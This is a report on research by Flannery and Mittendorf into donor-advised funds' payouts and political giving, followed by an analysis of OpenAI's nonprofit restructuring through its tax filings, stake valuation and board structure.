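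In the most detailed of these studies, *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?* (2025), Flannery and Mittendorf counted a charity as politically engaged if it spent more than 1 percent of its budget on lobbying, had an affiliate involved in election campaigns, or reported campaign activity of its own. The Environmental Defense Fund met two of these criteria in 2022. Lobbying made up 2.4 percent of its spending, and an affiliate reported more than $8 million in campaign spending.

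The data covered 721,181 annual returns from operating charities for 2020 to 2022. Politically engaged charities filed 1.2 percent of them. These charities received 5.9 percent of the sponsors' identifiable grants but 3.6 percent of contributions from other sources, and there was a gap in every year. National sponsors gave a larger share to politically engaged charities than community foundations did. Sponsors that relied more heavily on DAFs also gave them a larger share than sponsors that relied less on DAFs.

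Flannery and Mittendorf also looked at charities that the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights group, lists as hate or antigovernment groups. These charities received a very small share of all money, but DAF sponsors funded them at 3.5 times the rate of other sources and supplied more than a quarter of their contributions. The researchers acknowledge that critics call the list politically biased.

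To test whether secrecy was a motive, the researchers looked at private foundations, which must publish their grants but have to name only the sponsor when they give through a DAF. They used software to match recipients' names and found that sponsors with more foundation money gave a larger share to politically engaged charities. For the groups on the SPLC's list, the relationship was not statistically significant.

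The higher rate of political giving is well supported, but the motive is less certain. The comparison group is all other private contributions, including those of many small donors. People with DAFs are probably richer and may give differently whether or not they use a DAF. Foundations also have another reason to use DAFs, since grants to DAFs count toward their required 5 percent payout. The data cannot be used to trace a particular foundation's money to a political charity, because sponsors combine all their accounts on Form 990.

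The authors also asked whether sponsors ever refuse donors' requests. TaxProf Blog's *DAF Sponsors Should Stand Up for Nonprofit Sector Independence* (2026) reports that Fidelity Charitable, Vanguard Charitable and Schwab's affiliate DAFgiving360 suspended grants to the SPLC in spring 2026. The three had supplied about 7 percent of the group's 2025 contributions, according to ProPublica, and 16 state attorneys general objected to the suspension. Sponsors can therefore use their legal control, even if they seldom do.

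In a December 2025 article, which the Institute for Policy Studies carried under the title *Donor-Advised Funds Have More Money Than Ever*, Flannery and Mittendorf reported that social service charities get 25 percent of all giving but 20 percent of giving from donor-advised funds (DAFs). They are now studying whether community foundations become less focused on their own areas when they try to attract DAF donors.

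### Payout rates and account-level data

Sponsors' best argument is that DAFs pay out quickly on average. In 2024 they granted $64.89 billion, according to TaxProf Blog's *The DAF Boom, in Political Context*. That was 25.3 percent of what the accounts held at the start of the year, about five times the minimum payout required of private foundations. The head of one community foundation wrote in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a donor can also open a DAF in minutes and needs no accountants or long tax forms. The Council on Foundations (2026), which represents grantmakers, adds that DAFs can send money quickly in an emergency and keep it available when other giving falls. Flannery and Mittendorf accept that donors may also have good reasons for anonymity, particularly if they fear persecution of the groups they support.

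In "We Need Donor Advised Fund Sponsors to Unleash Their Data" (2018), published by Philanthropy Daily, Mittendorf responded to the argument about payouts from donor-advised funds. If every account pays out 20 percent a year, a minimum payout may be unnecessary. If half pay out 40 percent and half pay nothing, the average can still be the same, but there is a case for a minimum. He asked sponsors to publish how many accounts paid out at each rate. He argued that donor privacy was not a good reason to refuse, because sponsors could do this without naming anyone.

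He also wanted data on investment returns, fees and the types of assets donated. Donors get weaker tax benefits for giving private foundations noncash assets other than publicly traded stock, so he thought DAFs were less likely to have drawn those gifts away from foundations. He found it more plausible that DAFs were delaying gifts to working charities, though some of those donors might otherwise have kept the assets. Mittendorf also argued that DAFs had not raised total giving, because giving had stayed roughly constant as a share of the economy. This evidence is suggestive, but giving might have fallen without DAFs.

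The disagreement over payout is about whether averages are enough to decide on a minimum. Averages show how much money leaves DAFs each year, but not how many accounts a minimum would affect or how much money those accounts hold, so Mittendorf is right that the decision requires account-level data. The data would have to include each account's size and age, because a thousand idle accounts of $5,000 matter less than one of $500 million, and an account opened last month has had little time to make grants.

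Whether to disclose who funds political charities is a harder question, because disclosure would identify donors. One proposal that Flannery and Mittendorf mention would have sponsors report each account's major donors and grants at least to the IRS, which would protect privacy better than publishing the names.

### Proposed federal rules

The Treasury Department and the IRS proposed rules for donor-advised funds (DAFs) in November 2023. According to the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966*, the rules would define what counts as a DAF, who counts as a donor or adviser, and which distributions are taxable. Mittendorf pointed out in an article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the rules concern what DAFs can be used for and do not set a deadline for paying the money out.

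The rules were still proposals in May 2026. The government had planned to work on final versions in the year to June 30, 2026, the period covered by the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan*. The accounting firm RSM notes that the plan listed them under "Deregulation and burden reduction". Judging by a KPMG summary (2025), other DAF projects appear to have dropped off the list, including one on how charities should count DAF grants when showing that they have enough public support to avoid becoming private foundations. At present, a DAF grant can help a charity pass that test even if the money originally came from a single wealthy donor.

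## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and conversion

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit formerly called OpenAI, Inc., pledged to give away $1 billion over the next year. The Foundation holds shares in OpenAI's for-profit company and appoints that company's board. In the Associated Press article *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, Beaty (2026) quoted an email from Mittendorf about the nonprofit's tax filings.

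Mittendorf cautioned that the forms were not well suited to showing OpenAI's activities, or how far those activities served its charitable mission. He wrote that people tend to focus on the money and ask whether the value OpenAI has created is going to a charitable purpose. He thought it equally important to ask "whether the product they are developing is serving humanity as they envisioned."

He made a similar point about the Clinton Foundation in 2015, that grants are a poor measure of a charity that does its own work. A company controlled by the nonprofit does OpenAI's main work, which is building AI. The quoted comments do not address the main dispute among other experts, which is whether the nonprofit received enough when OpenAI restructured.

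### From research lab to foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, investors' profits were capped, and anything above the caps was to go to the nonprofit.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. Its board argued that the change would help the nonprofit raise funds and pursue its mission, according to Fortune (2024). Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had already sued, accusing OpenAI of breaking an agreement to operate as a nonprofit. The case was still awaiting trial in March 2026.

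OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). That month, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general to reject a petition's claim that it had breached a charitable trust. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose a revised restructuring. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of it.

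### What an accountant can read from the filings

The nonprofit's tax returns, summarized in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, show an organization that shrank as OpenAI grew:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $50.0 million | $51.5 million | $25.9 million |
| 2019 | $31.9 million | $3.3 million | $31.0 million |
| 2022 | $0.04 million | $1.3 million | $18.8 million |
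| 2024 | $0.7 million | $7.8 million | $14.7 million |

Expenses fell in 2019 because most of the work moved to the new subsidiary. In 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, the nonprofit reported revenue of $44,485.

OpenAI's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists $14.1 million in cash and almost no other assets. It reports zero for publicly traded securities, other securities and program-related investments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the return on November 17, 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring.

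Form 990 covers one legal entity, so the nonprofit's form leaves out the company's sales, staff and computing costs. A parent's balance sheet normally lists a business it controls at roughly the amount the parent invested, adjusted for later profits and losses. Heavy losses can reduce that figure to zero even while investors are paying billions for the business's shares. This may be why OpenAI's nonprofit reported no investments. The power to appoint a board does not count as an asset. That control appears on the main form mostly as ticked boxes, such as those confirming that the nonprofit is related to another organization and takes part in a joint venture with a taxable one.

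Combined audited statements could have filled this gap, as they did in the argument over the Clinton Foundation's program spending. But OpenAI's nonprofit reported that it had no audited statements for 2024, either its own or combined ones. An outside accountant compiled or reviewed its accounts, which involves much less checking than an audit.

The return also shows that an overhead ratio can mean little. Management cost $103,242 and fundraising nothing, so overhead was 1.3 percent of spending. It was this low partly because related organizations paid most of the people who ran the nonprofit. Current and former officers and directors received $12,933 from the nonprofit and about $1.55 million from related organizations, which paid several directors $140,000 each. The return still counts eight of the nine directors as independent, which the IRS definition allows because it disregards reasonable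 fees for serving on a board.

Mittendorf's criticism of the forms stands, although the best argument against it is that Form 990 includes space for charities to describe what they achieved. OpenAI used that space to describe the company's work, including early research on its video model Sora, free access to its o1-mini model and a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory. But OpenAI chose these examples itself, and 99 percent of the $7.7 million in program expenses reported beside them was grants to other organizations. A reader cannot tell what the products cost or whether they did more good than harm.

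The written parts can still be informative. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that the 2024 return dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement. An earlier version also described OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The removal of "safely" is weak evidence about OpenAI's conduct, since OpenAI had publicly used similar wording without it for years.

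### Why fair value is hard to judge

When a charity's business becomes for-profit, the charitable sector must receive fair value for what it gives up. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, promised in 2024 that the nonprofit would get "full value" for its stake, according to Fortune (2024). Investors valued the company at $157 billion at the time and $500 billion a year later, when a 26 percent stake was worth $130 billion.

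The nonprofit's financial records don't help verify the value of its stake. It received about $138 million in contributions from 2016 to 2024, and the stake was worth more than 900 times that amount. The $500 billion valuation is also an estimate, because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a public market. If it was 10 percent too high, the stake was worth $13 billion less, a difference almost 900 times the total assets on the nonprofit's 2024 return.

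It is even harder to value what the nonprofit gave up. Suppose the old caps limited investors to a total of $400 billion, and the nonprofit would receive everything above that. The table compares that claim with a 26 percent stake. The $400 billion figure is invented, and the real contracts were more complicated.

| Total value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's 26 percent stake |
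|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $100 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $600 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $520 billion |

The old claim is worth more than the shares only if the company does extremely well, which in this example means reaching a value above about $540 billion. If the company were certain to end up worth either $300 billion or $1 trillion, the old claim would be worth more on average whenever the chance of $1 trillion exceeded 19 percent. A fair price therefore depends on a forecast of OpenAI's future, and tax returns don't include one.

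Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired outside lawyers and financial analysts from the investment bank Moelis for the talks with OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Her spokesman said such interventions are rare and usually concern nonprofit hospitals. Hospitals are easier to value than OpenAI because they have long records of income and many similar hospitals have been sold.

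The estimate has since risen. The Foundation's interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*.

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public but had not settled on a date, Inside Philanthropy reported. A public offering would require the company to publish audited accounts, and trading would set a market price for the Foundation's shares, but neither would show what the old profit rights would have been worth.

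### The missing 5 percent

As a public charity, the Foundation has no minimum payout. If it were a private foundation and its whole stake counted as an investment, it would have to pay out 5 percent a year, which is $6.5 billion on the stake's October 2025 value or about $8.4 billion on its value at the end of that year.

The Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025 percent of its year-end stake. Nearly all of it went to 208 community nonprofits in a single $40.5 million round, described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The $1 billion pledged in March 2026 would still be only 0.6 percent of the stake. The Foundation has also committed $25 billion to health research and to preparing society for AI. That equals about three years of 5 percent payouts, but Beaty notes that the Foundation gave no time frame.

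The nonprofit counts as a public charity partly because the usual test measures the support an organization receives, not the value of its assets. From 2020 to 2024 it reported total support of $8.9 million, of which $7.7 million, or 86.75 percent, was public, far above the required third. Increases in the value of shares and gains from selling them do not affect this percentage.

Dividends count as support, but not as public support. Adding a $100 million dividend to the 2020–2024 figures would cut the public share to about 7 percent, and the Foundation would then need another legal basis for its public charity status. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualified as a public charity after the restructuring and considers what would happen if it did not. The Foundation might have to sell some of its shares, which could be more serious than the payout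 requirement, because a private foundation and its insiders generally may not own more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock.

OpenAI argues that if the Foundation keeps its shares, its giving can grow along with the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). This is reasonable if the company keeps growing, but keeping the shares ties nearly all of the Foundation's wealth to one company's success.

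The Foundation could sell shares to fund grants without losing control of the company. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation also holds a special Class N share, which lets it control the company's board even if it sells its whole 26 percent stake. The need to keep control is therefore a poor reason for small grants. A better reason is that large blocks of shares are hard to sell while the company remains private.

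### Did the nonprofit get enough?

Defenders of the restructuring say the nonprofit kept control and gained an asset it can sell. A nonprofit management expert quoted in Northeastern University's *What does OpenAI’s restructuring mean for the future of the AI industry?* (2025) called it a smart move that would bring in more investment while preserving OpenAI's nonprofit roots. The company's directors must also put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security.

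That rule was among 20 concessions the two attorneys general obtained, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). This group of critics called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission." The directors may weigh the mission against profit on matters other than safety and security.

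Other critics doubt that the Foundation's board will use its power over the company. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal. The agreement with California required the Foundation to add one director who was not on the company's board. The Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

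The Foundation is supposed to overrule the company when profit and the mission conflict, but most of its directors would be overruling a decision they had helped make as members of the company's board. Parent organizations often put their own directors on a subsidiary's board, which keeps the parent informed.

The financial objection is that the nonprofit sold too cheaply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that it had held most of the company's future profits and lost more than $250 billion, possibly more than $500 billion, though he left the full calculation to others. The lower figure, added to the $130 billion the nonprofit kept, implies that it had owned at least 76 percent of a $500 billion company. The higher figure is possible only if the company was worth more than $500 billion.

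The best answer to Mowshowitz is that the old claim might have been worth less if OpenAI had kept the old structure, because investors dislike caps on their profits and might have put in less money. In the invented example above, the nonprofit does better with 26 percent of a $1 trillion company ($260 billion) than with the old claim on a $500 billion company ($100 billion). But if OpenAI could have reached $1 trillion under the caps as well, the nonprofit gave up $340 billion.

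The case for the deal is stronger on control than on price. The nonprofit kept formal control of the company, although its board overlaps with the company's, which makes it less likely to use that control. Whether the price was fair depends on how much investment the profit caps would have driven away and how likely enormous profits were. OpenAI has told investors and the public to expect AI that transforms the economy, and the more likely that is, the more valuable the nonprofit's old claim to profits above the caps was. The Foundation's rights to further shares may make up part of the difference.
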